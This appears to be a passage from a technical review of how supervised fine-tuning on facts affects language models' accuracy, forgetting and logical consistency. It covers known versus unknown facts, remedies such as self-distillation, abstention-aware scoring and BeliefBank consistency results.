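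| Category | Rule | Example | Share of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct, but not all | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 26% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 18% |
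| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 33% |

The categories are estimates, because a model might answer an Unknown question correctly on the 171st attempt, and a lucky guess can make a fact look known. Still, the Unknown label held up well, since the fine-tuned models never answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, whatever data they were trained on.

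The first experiment varied the share of Unknown facts in the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the number of examples fixed. At every training length, test accuracy fell as the share of Unknown facts rose. With early stopping, removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference, so accuracy fell because they had taken the place of known ones. At that point the model had fitted most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. After 50 epochs it had fitted them all, and the Unknown examples themselves lowered accuracy. When half the examples were Unknown, test accuracy was 43.0% with early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs.

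Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear regression. Let K be the number of known examples that the model has fitted, divided by the size of the training set, and let U be the same for Unknown examples. Then, in percentage points,

test accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Fitting a known example therefore raises accuracy about as much as fitting an Unknown one lowers it. The regression explains 86% of the variance but predicts individual runs only roughly. For the half-and-half mixture with every example fitted, it predicts 36.4%, while the measured accuracy is 38.8%.

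The effect also extended to kinds of question absent from the training data, such as "Who founded [E]?", with smaller coefficients of +3.2 and −3.0. No trained fact answers these questions, which suggests that part of what the model learns is general. Kaplan and colleagues interpret the harm from Unknown examples as forgetting.

### Why uncertain facts teach more than certain ones

In a second experiment, Gekhman and colleagues trained on 6,142 examples from a single category at a time. They compared the results with a natural mixture of all four. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with early stopping except in the last column:

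| Training facts | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown | All, after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 | 40.0 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 | 43.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 0.4 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 25.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 98.0 | 67.6 | 14.1 | 1.8 | 41.8 |

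Training on MaybeKnown facts made the model 3.1 points more accurate than training on the facts it knew best. About 2.5 of those points came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was 69.9% instead of 60.1%. Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions had almost no room to improve.

The gradient may explain this. The push on a correct token shrinks as its probability nears 1, so training changes very little when the model is already sure of a fact and much more when it is less certain. An Unknown fact also produces a large push, but the model has no existing association to strengthen, so the update has to create one for that fact alone. With a MaybeKnown fact, the model has the answer stored but often gives a different one. An update that makes it give the stored answer may also help with other facts that it has stored but often gets wrong.

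This account is only plausible, because the experiment measured accuracy and not changes inside the model. The WeaklyKnown row also shows that a model's uncertainty about a fact is not enough to make the fact good training material. Training on WeaklyKnown facts gave lower accuracy than training on HighlyKnown ones, and with early stopping it did not help even on WeaklyKnown test questions. Perhaps many of those facts are close to unknown, and the model got one answer in 170 right by luck.

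A developer may not need to select MaybeKnown facts. The natural mixture was just as accurate with early stopping, at 43.5%, although it lost more accuracy when training continued.

Training on Unknown facts for 50 epochs gave the worst result, reducing accuracy from 37.5% to 25.8%. Most of the loss was on facts that the model had known well. Accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8% on HighlyKnown questions and from 52.9% to 36.6% on MaybeKnown questions, and rose only from 0.6% to 3.2% on Unknown questions.

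These results come from one model. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama models and found a similar effect. Closed-book performance varied by more than 12% depending on how well the model already knew the training facts. Models trained on 1,920 examples also did up to 14% worse than models trained on only 240, so adding more facts to the training set can lower accuracy on other questions.

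### Does fine-tuning mainly teach a model to use what it already knows?

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models get most of their factual knowledge from pre-training, and that fine-tuning teaches them to use it more efficiently. The evidence is strong for facts outside the training set. Every version of their model failed on nearly all Unknown test questions, and the versions differed in accuracy almost entirely on known ones.

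Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found the same with a different model and a different kind of fact. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the codes for 400 biological terms and tested it on 379 other terms whose codes it had got wrong. Over 20 epochs, the model gave the correct code at any point for only 22 of these (5.8%). The gains were concentrated among 40 terms for which the original model had produced the right code at least once in 50 random samples, and were negligible among the rest.

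This kind of training is worthwhile only if models have a good deal of knowledge that they fail to use, and it seems that they do. About 67% of the test questions counted as known to PaLM 2-S, meaning that at least one of its 170 answers to each was correct, but the best fine-tuned version scored 43.6%.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for the same gap in much stronger models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that led up to it. They counted it as *known* only if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, two of which went from the original answer back to the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered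 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. The study involved no fine-tuning, so it shows how much recall could improve but not how much of that improvement cross-entropy training could produce.

Reinforcement learning is another way to train recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) applies it to closed-book questions that the model must answer without reasoning steps, and attributes the improvements mainly to better recall. The model is rewarded only when it produces a correct answer, so the reward can strengthen only answers that it already sometimes gives. Cross-entropy training raises the probability of the recorded answer even if the model has never produced it.

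Fine-tuning can still teach a model new facts, as it did in several of these studies, but the models learned them more slowly than familiar ones. In the experiment with 800 medical terms, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found that the model needed an average of 2.9 epochs to learn a code that it had already produced in random samples, and 11.4 epochs to learn one that it had not. By the end, it had learned 98.4% of the first group and 69.7% of the second.

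Large amounts of varied text can do much better. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, took 200 Wikipedia passages and had a language model rewrite them over and over as explanations, case studies, discussions, questions and answers, and other forms. They then continued the pre-training of Qwen 2.5 7B on the result and asked it 974 questions about the passages without showing it the passages:

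| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3% |
| 5 rewritten samples per passage | 58.2% |
| 27 samples per passage | 70.7% |
| 3,200 samples per passage | 91.3% |

The original model scored 91.4% when it could read the passages, so the training helped almost as much as access to the text. Training on the same quantity of generated questions and answers alone gave 89.6%, so the question-answer format is not the main obstacle to learning new facts. A knowledge base that states each fact once probably gives the model too little to learn from.

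However, the largest training set had about 120 million tokens, 4,000 times as many as the original passages. The method was also less effective on longer documents, where training on 455 million tokens raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 39.3% to 57.0%. All of these questions concerned material in the training data, so the results are consistent with the finding that models rarely learn facts missing from the training data.

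### Why some facts cannot be inferred from others

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why extra training on some facts often cannot help a model with others. They call a fact *arbitrary* if no pattern in the data determines it. For example, learning a thousand people's birthdays does not help a model predict another person's.

In their formal version, each question has a set R of possible answers, and the correct one is a uniform random draw from R, independent of the answers to all other questions. If the training data D do not contain the question, then for every answer r in R,

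P(r is correct | D) = 1/|R|

If a person's birthday is not in the training data, a model has a 1 in 365 chance (0.27%) of guessing it correctly, however many other birthdays it has learned. Its lowest expected cross-entropy on the question is log 365, or 5.90, which it reaches by spreading its probability evenly over the 365 dates. No training method or model size can improve on these figures.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) contrasts arbitrary facts with systematic ones such as arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and apply it to new cases. Many facts fall between the two. A town's name is often a clue to its country but is little help in working out who was born there. In the EntityQuestions training data, PaLM 2-S never produced the correct answer for about 5% of the questions asking which country something is in, compared with 53% of those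 asking where a person was born. BeliefBank is closer to the systematic end because many of its labels follow from general rules about categories.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a lower bound on errors. Let N be the number of training examples. The *singleton rate*, s, is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by N. With probability at least 99%, a model trained on arbitrary facts has

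error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures how miscalibrated the model's probabilities are. Cross-entropy training tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. The singleton rate matters because, by an estimate due to Alan Turing, the share of examples seen exactly once approximates the probability that the next example will be new. The model can only guess or abstain on questions it has never seen.

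If a model trains on 100 million statements of birthdays, 20% of them singletons, and is perfectly calibrated in this sense, the bound gives an error rate of at least 18%. For a training set of 6,142 examples, the third term alone is greater than 1, so the bound places no limit on the error rate. The bound applies to pre-training and does not predict how a model will behave after fine-tuning on a small knowledge base. The simpler argument about independent facts applies to training sets of any size.

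A model can avoid errors if it can abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and return "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors but would be poorly calibrated. The baseline is usually not trained to abstain, since its training data pair every question with a substantive answer.

Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answer to every Unknown training question in their half-and-half mixture with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. But it gave fewer correct answers, about 36 per 100 questions instead of 43.

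Ordinary accuracy therefore favours the version that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks have this fault. They propose awarding one point for a correct answer and none for abstaining, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p gains by answering only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, and the model that always answered would score −14 per 100 questions, while the one trained to abstain would score about +14.

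## Why can learning new answers damage old ones, and can this be prevented?

A model that learns new answers can lose answers it used to get right. Kaplan and colleagues call this *factual forgetting*. They found that it depends mainly on how closely the new subjects resemble the old ones, and that an extra loss term can prevent most of it. Other researchers disagree about the cause, and every remedy so far has some drawback.

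### Two stages of training

Kaplan and colleagues trained each model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. The questions covered four relations, such as which country a place is in and what language a work is in. They measured forgetting on well-known facts that did not appear in the training data.

In the first one or two epochs, Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned the question-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points, levelling off once the model had learned nearly all of them. When Kaplan and colleagues left the unknown facts out of the training data, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the damage came from learning new facts, not from fine-tuning itself.

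The two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, lost 11–12 points. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model knew only partly (MaybeKnown facts), dropping from 64% to 43% in the 1.5B model and by 18–19 points in the larger ones.

### Three explanations and a test

One possible cause is that the model copies the pattern of its training data, where every question comes with an answer, and so may learn to produce plausible answers regardless of what it knows. If this is the main cause, training on facts the model doesn't know should do similar damage whatever their subjects are called.

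Another possible cause is limited capacity. If the model lacks room for both old and new facts, the damage should spread across all kinds of old facts and grow with the number of new ones.

The third is interference. A model represents similar subjects in similar ways, so an update that changes its answer about one may also change its answer about another. If interference is the cause, the damage should be concentrated among old facts whose subjects resemble those of the new facts.

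To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a country. Some had names made from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both used the same question template. Training on a million new facts with place-like names lowered the model's held-out accuracy by 39 points. Training on facts with random identifiers lowered it by only 0–4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million.

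The model learned all the new facts in both conditions, so neither the number of facts nor the reward for answering can explain the difference. The type of answer also mattered little. With place-like names, the model lost 38–41 points at a million facts, whether the answers were real countries, invented ones or random labels.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried intermediate cases, replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. They measured how similar each group was to real cities in the model's last layer before any fine-tuning, then trained on 10,000 facts from each group:

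| New subjects | Average similarity to real cities | Held-out accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Place-like names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is good evidence for interference, although the test covered only one relation.

### The associative-memory account

Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference with an *associative memory*, a simple model of how a network might store pairs. Each subject x has a vector k(x), called its key, and each answer y has a vector u(y). The memory is a matrix with one term for each stored fact:

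W = Σ u(answer to x) k(x)ᵀ

To answer a question about x, the model computes a score for every candidate answer and returns the one with the highest score:

s(y, x) = u(y)ᵀ W k(x)

Real keys overlap, so the scores for a question about Milan include small contributions from other stored facts. If all keys were at right angles to each other, the question would retrieve only the answer stored for Milan.

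Now suppose we train the model on "Bergadena is in Greece". One gradient step with learning rate η changes the memory by

ΔW = η [u(Greece) − ū] k(Bergadena)ᵀ

where ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them for Bergadena. The scores for Milan therefore change by

Δs(y, Milan) = η (u(y) · [u(Greece) − ū]) (k(Bergadena) · k(Milan))

This is the one-step influence formula with key overlap replacing feature overlap. The answers determine how strong the update is, and the key overlap determines how much of it affects the model's output for Milan.

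For example, suppose the answer vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and η is 1. Suppose also that the model initially gives Italy a probability of 0.6 and Greece 0.1 for Bergadena. If the keys of Bergadena and Milan overlap by 0.7, Greece's score for Milan rises by 0.63 and Italy's falls by 0.42. If Italy's score for Milan had been 1 higher than Greece's, the model would now place Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, Italy's lead would shrink by only 0.15.

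With many new facts, the pushes go in different directions and partly cancel, but their spread still grows. Let S be the sum of the squared overlaps between an old subject's key and the keys of all the new subjects. Let m be the old answer's lead over its closest competitor before training, and d the number of dimensions in the vectors. Then, approximately,

P(forgetting) ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d)))

where g is a decreasing function. Forgetting becomes more likely with more new facts, more overlap or a higher learning rate, and less likely when the model was more confident of the old answer. This fits the heavier losses on MaybeKnown facts.

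Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much. Their account treats the keys as fixed during training, and its proof assumes that no two new facts share an answer, which was not true of the experiments. The formula also makes a wrong prediction if we take the measured similarities as the overlaps. With an average similarity of 0.45, a million random identifiers give S a value of at least 200,000, whereas 10,000 place-like names cannot give it more than 10,000. The formula would then predict more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, while the names caused a loss of 10.3. Perhaps much of the 0.45 is similarity that all representations share and that does little harm.

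### Are the old facts erased?

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, argue that much of the loss is temporary. They trained a small network on invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on facts about new people, using only half of the possible answers. Recall collapsed for old facts with answers in the other half. It partly recovered as training continued on the new facts alone, then slowly declined.

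Their explanation also starts from overlapping keys. Questions of the same kind have similar representations, so the early updates shift all of them, old and new, towards the new answers. The new answers outrank the old ones, but the differences between the old representations survive. When the model later learns the new facts individually, this common shift interferes because the network rescales each representation to a fixed length. Further training reduces the shift, and many old answers return. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting loss.

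Palit and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. The model regained old facts during training when the new facts were about invented people with random attributes, but not when they were about real products. In both cases, removing the single largest direction from each weight update restored most of the lost facts, so they must still have been in the model. Removing a random direction of the same size had no such effect.

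Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the representations of old subjects changed relative to one another. They measured this in runs of up to 100 epochs, so the changes may reflect the slow, lasting damage that Palit and colleagues also observed.

### Other evidence about the cause

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, place more emphasis on *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the current prediction. They fine-tuned models on questions about invented people. When all the training facts of one type, such as university subjects, were new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Its attention to the person's name also fell. Penalizing changes to the attention layers' output reduced the drop in accuracy, which suggests that attention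 is part of the cause. But the link is imperfect, because attention to names kept falling on some test sets where accuracy improved.

They also found that the damage spread mainly through shared wording. After training on new facts in one reasoning task, accuracy fell by 17–19% on tasks with similar wording, whether or not they had the same meaning, and by only 6–7% on differently worded ones. Kaplan and colleagues describe the overlap in their experiment as semantic, but names built from pieces of real names also share wording with the real ones. Their random identifiers, though, did little harm despite appearing in the same question template as real places, so shared question wording is not enough on its own to cause much damage.

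Some evidence also suggests that copied answering behaviour contributes to the damage. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.1 8B between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts. The original model refused to answer about 15% of their test questions, but after training on ten or more new facts it almost never refused. Training on ten facts also halved the number of different answers the model gave, and it answered "Alençon" 9,393 times. Such overused answers accounted for 29% of the well-known facts lost in that run, but for only about 1% in runs with 500 new facts.

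Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, varied how many of the factual claims in the training responses were already known to Qwen 3 4B. They kept the prompts and the number of example refusals the same. When all the claims were known, the fine-tuned model refused 214 of 500 requests for biographies, and evidence supported 51.8% of the claims in those it wrote. When none were known, it refused only 4, and the share of supported claims was 39.1%. (The responses with only unknown claims were also somewhat shorter, which the experiment did not control for.)

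These results suggest that training on unknown facts teaches a model to answer when it should not. Kaplan and colleagues instead studied errors on questions that the model could answer before training. Interference may cause most of the lost knowledge, while imitating the answers in the training data may cause false claims about facts the model never knew.

### Remedies that avoid learning new facts

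Early stopping is the simplest remedy. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, stopping at the peak would preserve 93% accuracy on old facts, but the model would have learned few of the new ones. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a lower learning rate, which reduces forgetting but leaves accuracy on the new task below that of competing methods.

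Removing unknown facts from the data protects well-known facts even better, but a developer first has to question the model repeatedly to find out what it knows. Filtering the data can also harm weakly known facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on well-known facts, accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts fell from about 16% to 4–5%. After training on the full mixture, it was about 14%.

Training on partly known facts also does not prevent all forgetting. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2 7B only on MaybeKnown facts. About 21% of the facts the model had known well dropped to a lower category, although some of this drop was random variation between tests. They then added a second round of training on facts that had become partly known, mixed with a sample of well-known ones to limit further losses.

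A developer can also freeze part of the network. Transformer models alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store many facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers of the 1.5B model, it learned the question format and kept 93.1% accuracy on old facts but learned just 1% of the new ones. Training only the feed-forward layers gave nearly the same result as training everything. Partial restrictions gave intermediate results. For example, training two of the three feed-forward matrices taught the model 24% of the new facts and left held-out accuracy at 88.3%.

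Freezing therefore seems to work by preventing the model from learning new facts. Its success also depends on which parameters are frozen. In the 7–8B models, freezing everything except the attention parameters did not prevent forgetting, so Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to a single type of attention matrix.

### Self-distillation

*Self-distillation* lets a model learn new facts while penalising changes to its earlier predictions. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts so that it learned the format. They kept a frozen copy as the "teacher" and trained the model on the full mixture with the loss

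L = L_cross-entropy + λ KL(teacher ‖ model)

The KL term compares the two models' probabilities at each token of the training examples. Kaplan and colleagues set λ to 1 and used a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens both sets of probabilities before the comparison.

The two terms pull in different directions on a new fact, but the model can still learn it. If we leave out the temperature and let q be the teacher's probabilities, the loss with λ = 1 is lowest when

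p(new answer) = (1 + q(new answer))/2
p(any other answer) = q(that answer)/2

If the teacher gives Greece 0.1 and Italy 0.6 for Bergadena, the loss is lowest when the model gives Greece 0.55 and Italy 0.30. The model then answers "Greece", but training stops raising that probability well before it reaches 1, so it changes the model's predictions for Milan less.

The table compares self-distillation with other methods on the same data. The weight-based methods penalise large weights or changes to the weights, except for LoRA, which restricts the form those changes can take. One of them, *elastic weight consolidation*, protects the weights that matter most for known facts.

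| Method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Weight decay | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

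Self-distillation reduced the loss from about 15 points to about 2 and lowered accuracy on the new facts by only about one point. The associative-memory account suggests why it beats the weight-based methods. Those methods limit the size of an update regardless of which old facts it affects, whereas the KL term acts directly on the competing answers. In a test with 10,000 invented places, applying the KL term to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary. Applying it to 76 random tokens did not help.

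The method needs a second model's predictions during training, and a larger λ slows learning. It also preserves the teacher's predictions whether or not they are correct, so there is no reason to expect it to remove existing contradictions.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried the remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. Factual accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 below with self-distillation and 0.9 below with attention-only training. The factual test had only 229 questions, so the difference in accuracy between the two remedies is not meaningful. Attention-only training produced slightly worse responses to instructions.

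A model that keeps its old facts can still lose other abilities. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three models on new facts from technical and biomedical documents. The models' scores on five general benchmarks fell by an average of 28.1 points, mainly because they began to give very short responses. When asked for a letter persuading a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence.

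A KL penalty on the training answers still left a drop of 20.6 points. This penalty is similar to self-distillation, but it uses the original model as teacher and a smaller λ. Shi and colleagues then applied the penalty to the original model's own responses to 9,600 general instructions. This cut the drop to 2.4 points, and the models learned the new facts about as well as with standard fine-tuning. This method doubled the number of examples in each training step.

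### Changing the training data or its weights

Mixing known facts into the data can also help. Pletenev and colleagues found that training on 3,000 new facts made the model less reliable on 23.5% of test questions. Adding ten known facts for each new one reduced this to 14.9%, but the model then learned only 48% of the new facts in ten epochs, compared with 98% without them. Extra known facts did not help in every setting, and adding ten per new fact also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

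The order of the data also matters. Dang and colleagues trained on unknown facts first and known facts last, a method they call KnownPatch. When the known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy on old facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same data gave worse results. The runs normally lasted three epochs, probably too few for the model to learn most of the new facts, so they are better evidence about recovering old facts than about keeping new ones.

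*Group-balanced fine-tuning* changes how much each part of a training response counts. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, found that in a set of legal questions, citations took up 81% of the loss weight and the answers only 5%. They divided the tokens into K classes (here answers, citations and other prose) and gave each class equal weight:

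L = (1/K) Σ (average loss on the tokens in each class)

The answers' share of the weight rises from 5% to 33%. On Qwen3.5 9B, a score for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.65 with standard fine-tuning to 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. The model also identified 98% of the citations it had trained on, compared with 38% when Heimann and Jacob computed the loss only on the answers.

This helps a model learn new facts but does little to protect old ones. On citations from jurisdictions outside the training data, the original model scored 75%, the standard fine-tuned version 58% and the balanced version 60%. The potential gain is also smaller when the training targets are already short answers, as in EntityQuestions.

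*Knowledge-aligned fine-tuning* instead rewrites the training responses to fit the facts the model can already recall. In Recall Rewrite, the version that worked best for Becker and colleagues, a stronger model splits each response into individual claims and writes five questions about each one. The model to be trained answers every question twice. A claim stays in the response if at least two questions receive a supporting answer and no more than two receive a contradicting one. The stronger model then removes the other claims, or replaces the response with a refusal if too little remains.

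Becker and colleagues tested Recall Rewrite on Qwen 3 4B with requests for biographies. The average share of supported claims per response was 34.1% with standard fine-tuning and 76.4% with Recall Rewrite, but refusals were scored as fully supported. The model refused 252 of the 500 requests, up from 4, and the total number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. In the biographies it did write, the share of supported claims rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. Recall Rewrite therefore makes a model more reliable when it answers, but it is unsuitable for adding new facts because it removes them from the training data.

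## How does the baseline score when it is tested for logical consistency?

In published tests, the baseline scores badly on negation, and its score on implications depends on which facts it is trained on. Most of this evidence comes from Calanzone and colleagues, who applied the baseline to two models, using facts from BeliefBank. Macaw-Large became accurate and consistent on implications once its training facts were varied enough. Llama 2 7B gave the same answer to a statement and its negation about 90% of the time, but it had also failed to learn its training facts, so its result is weak evidence about the method.

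### The measures

Calanzone and colleagues measure factual accuracy with the F1 score on true statements. To measure negation self-consistency, they ask the model about each statement and its negation:

negation self-consistency = (pairs in which the model affirms exactly one statement) / (all pairs)

For implication, they count only the rules whose antecedent is true:

implication score = 1 − (rules with a true antecedent that the model breaks) / (rules with a true antecedent)

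In implication self-consistency, the model's own answers determine which antecedents are true. In the other version of the score, the knowledge base does.

The restriction to true antecedents comes from *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019). A rule with a false antecedent holds trivially, so a model can reduce its overall violation rate by affirming few antecedents. Li and colleagues studied models that judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. If sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B must contradict A. One of their models broke this rule on 18% of all sentence pairs, but on 60% of the pairs where it found a contradiction in at least one direction.

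The restricted score can also be high when a model affirms very few antecedents, so Li and colleagues treat the two rates as complementary and report both. Calanzone and colleagues report only restricted scores.

They also test reverse implications, such as "if an albatross is not an animal, it is not a bird". But their printed formulas count it as a violation when the model affirms that the albatross is not a bird, which is the answer the rule requires. This makes the reverse scores hard to interpret.

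### What constant answers score

A model can do well on some of these measures without knowing anything. Suppose that a share π of the statements is true, and that a model answers "true" at random with probability t. Its precision is π and its recall is t, so

F1 = 2πt / (π + t)

If 10% of the statements are true, a model that always answers "true" has an F1 score of 0.18, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.17. The table gives the results for four fixed strategies, assuming that every rule has a positive consequent, like "if X is a bird, then X is an animal":

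| Strategy | Accuracy | F1 | Negation self-consistency | Implication self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 90% | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Always "true" | 10% | 0.18 | 0 | 1 |
| "True", unless the statement contains "not" | 10% | 0.18 | 1 | 1 |
| "False", unless the statement contains "not" | 90% | 0 | 1 | undefined |

Accuracy and F1 here cover only the statements without "not". No single score in the table is enough to judge a model. The third strategy is perfectly consistent on both measures but wrong about 90% of the statements. The fourth is right about 90% of them and perfectly consistent under negation, but it never affirms a true statement.

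BeliefBank differs from this idealised case because some of its rules have negative consequents, such as "if X is a bird, then X is not a fish". A model that always answers "true" breaks all of these. Kassner and colleagues gave their system weaker backward rules, such as "if X has a tail, then X is a dog or a cat or …", partly to discourage the opposite strategy of treating everything as false.

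Some of the models that Calanzone and colleagues tested gave almost constant answers, so their scores show roughly what constant strategies achieve on the real data. With two solved examples in the prompt and the labels "correct" and "incorrect", the original Llama 2 7B scored 0.44 on F1 and 0.00 on negation, as we would expect if it affirmed every statement. If it did, the formula above implies that about 28% of the test statements were true. Calanzone and colleagues put the share of true facts at about 10%, but they also say they tested Llama on statements that appear only as consequents, and these may be true more often.

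The same run scored 0.64 on implication when the knowledge base supplied the antecedents. A model that apparently denied everything scored 0.35. The two scores add up to about 1 because exactly one of the two answers satisfies each rule. So about a third of the rules with true antecedents have negative consequents.

The self-consistency score is harder to explain. The run that affirmed everything scored only 0.28, although by definition it should have broken only the rules with negative consequents. About 70% of BeliefBank's rules have positive consequents, and nearly all the rules apply to every entity, so we would expect a score of about 0.7 or more. The published score may not have been calculated exactly as defined. Where a model seems to affirm nothing, the tables give a score of 0.00, although the score is strictly undefined in that case.

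Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, propose a correction for rules that are easy to satisfy by chance. Let P be the probability that a model's answers satisfy a rule, and P₀ the probability if every answer were a coin toss. The corrected score is

(P − P₀) / (1 − P₀)

An implication holds under three of the four possible pairs of answers, so P₀ is 0.75. Negation consistency holds under two, so P₀ is 0.5. A raw score of 0.90 therefore becomes 0.60 for implication and 0.80 for negation. (P₀ for implication is this high because the calculation includes rules with false antecedents. If we count only rules whose antecedent is true, a coin toss satisfies half of them.)

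Richardson and colleagues applied a pass/fail version of this score to models with no extra fine-tuning. The smallest Gemma 3 model satisfied implications better than chance in 80% of cases, while the largest, with 12 billion parameters, did so in 45%. The larger models tended to give a higher probability to a specific fact, such as that a golden retriever is a dog, than to the broader fact that it is a mammal. Richardson and colleagues caution that this does not mean larger models reason worse overall.

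### The BeliefBank experiment

Calanzone and colleagues took their data split from *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022). The training set has 1,072 facts about seven entities (albatross, computer, ant, adder, ape, cypress and daffodil). The test set has 12,636 facts about 85 other entities, such as poodles, eagles and oaks. Applying 2,224 general rules to particular entities gives 14,005 rules for the training set and 169,913 for the test set.

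They divided the facts into two groups by their role in the rules. The first group contains every statement that is an antecedent in at least one rule, even if it is a consequent in others. It has 796 statements in the training set and 9,504 in the test set. The second group contains statements that appear only as consequents, with 276 in the training set and 3,132 in the test set. A model trained only on the first group has to work out the second from what it already knows and from the rules, if the training includes them.

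The tests compare the baseline with models trained on a semantic loss, which is low when the model's answers probably satisfy a rule. They also include Mitchell and colleagues' system, which leaves the model unchanged and uses a solver to revise its answers.

### Macaw: from collapse to consistency

These are the test scores for Macaw-Large:

| Training facts | Method | F1, antecedents | F1, consequents | F1, all | Implication self-consistency |
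|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| None | Original model with solver | – | – | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Antecedents only | Baseline | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Antecedents only | Semantic loss | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 5% of all facts | Baseline | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 5% of all facts | Semantic loss | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 10% of all facts | Baseline | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
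| 10% of all facts | Semantic loss | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 75% of all facts | Baseline | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 75% of all facts | Semantic loss | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

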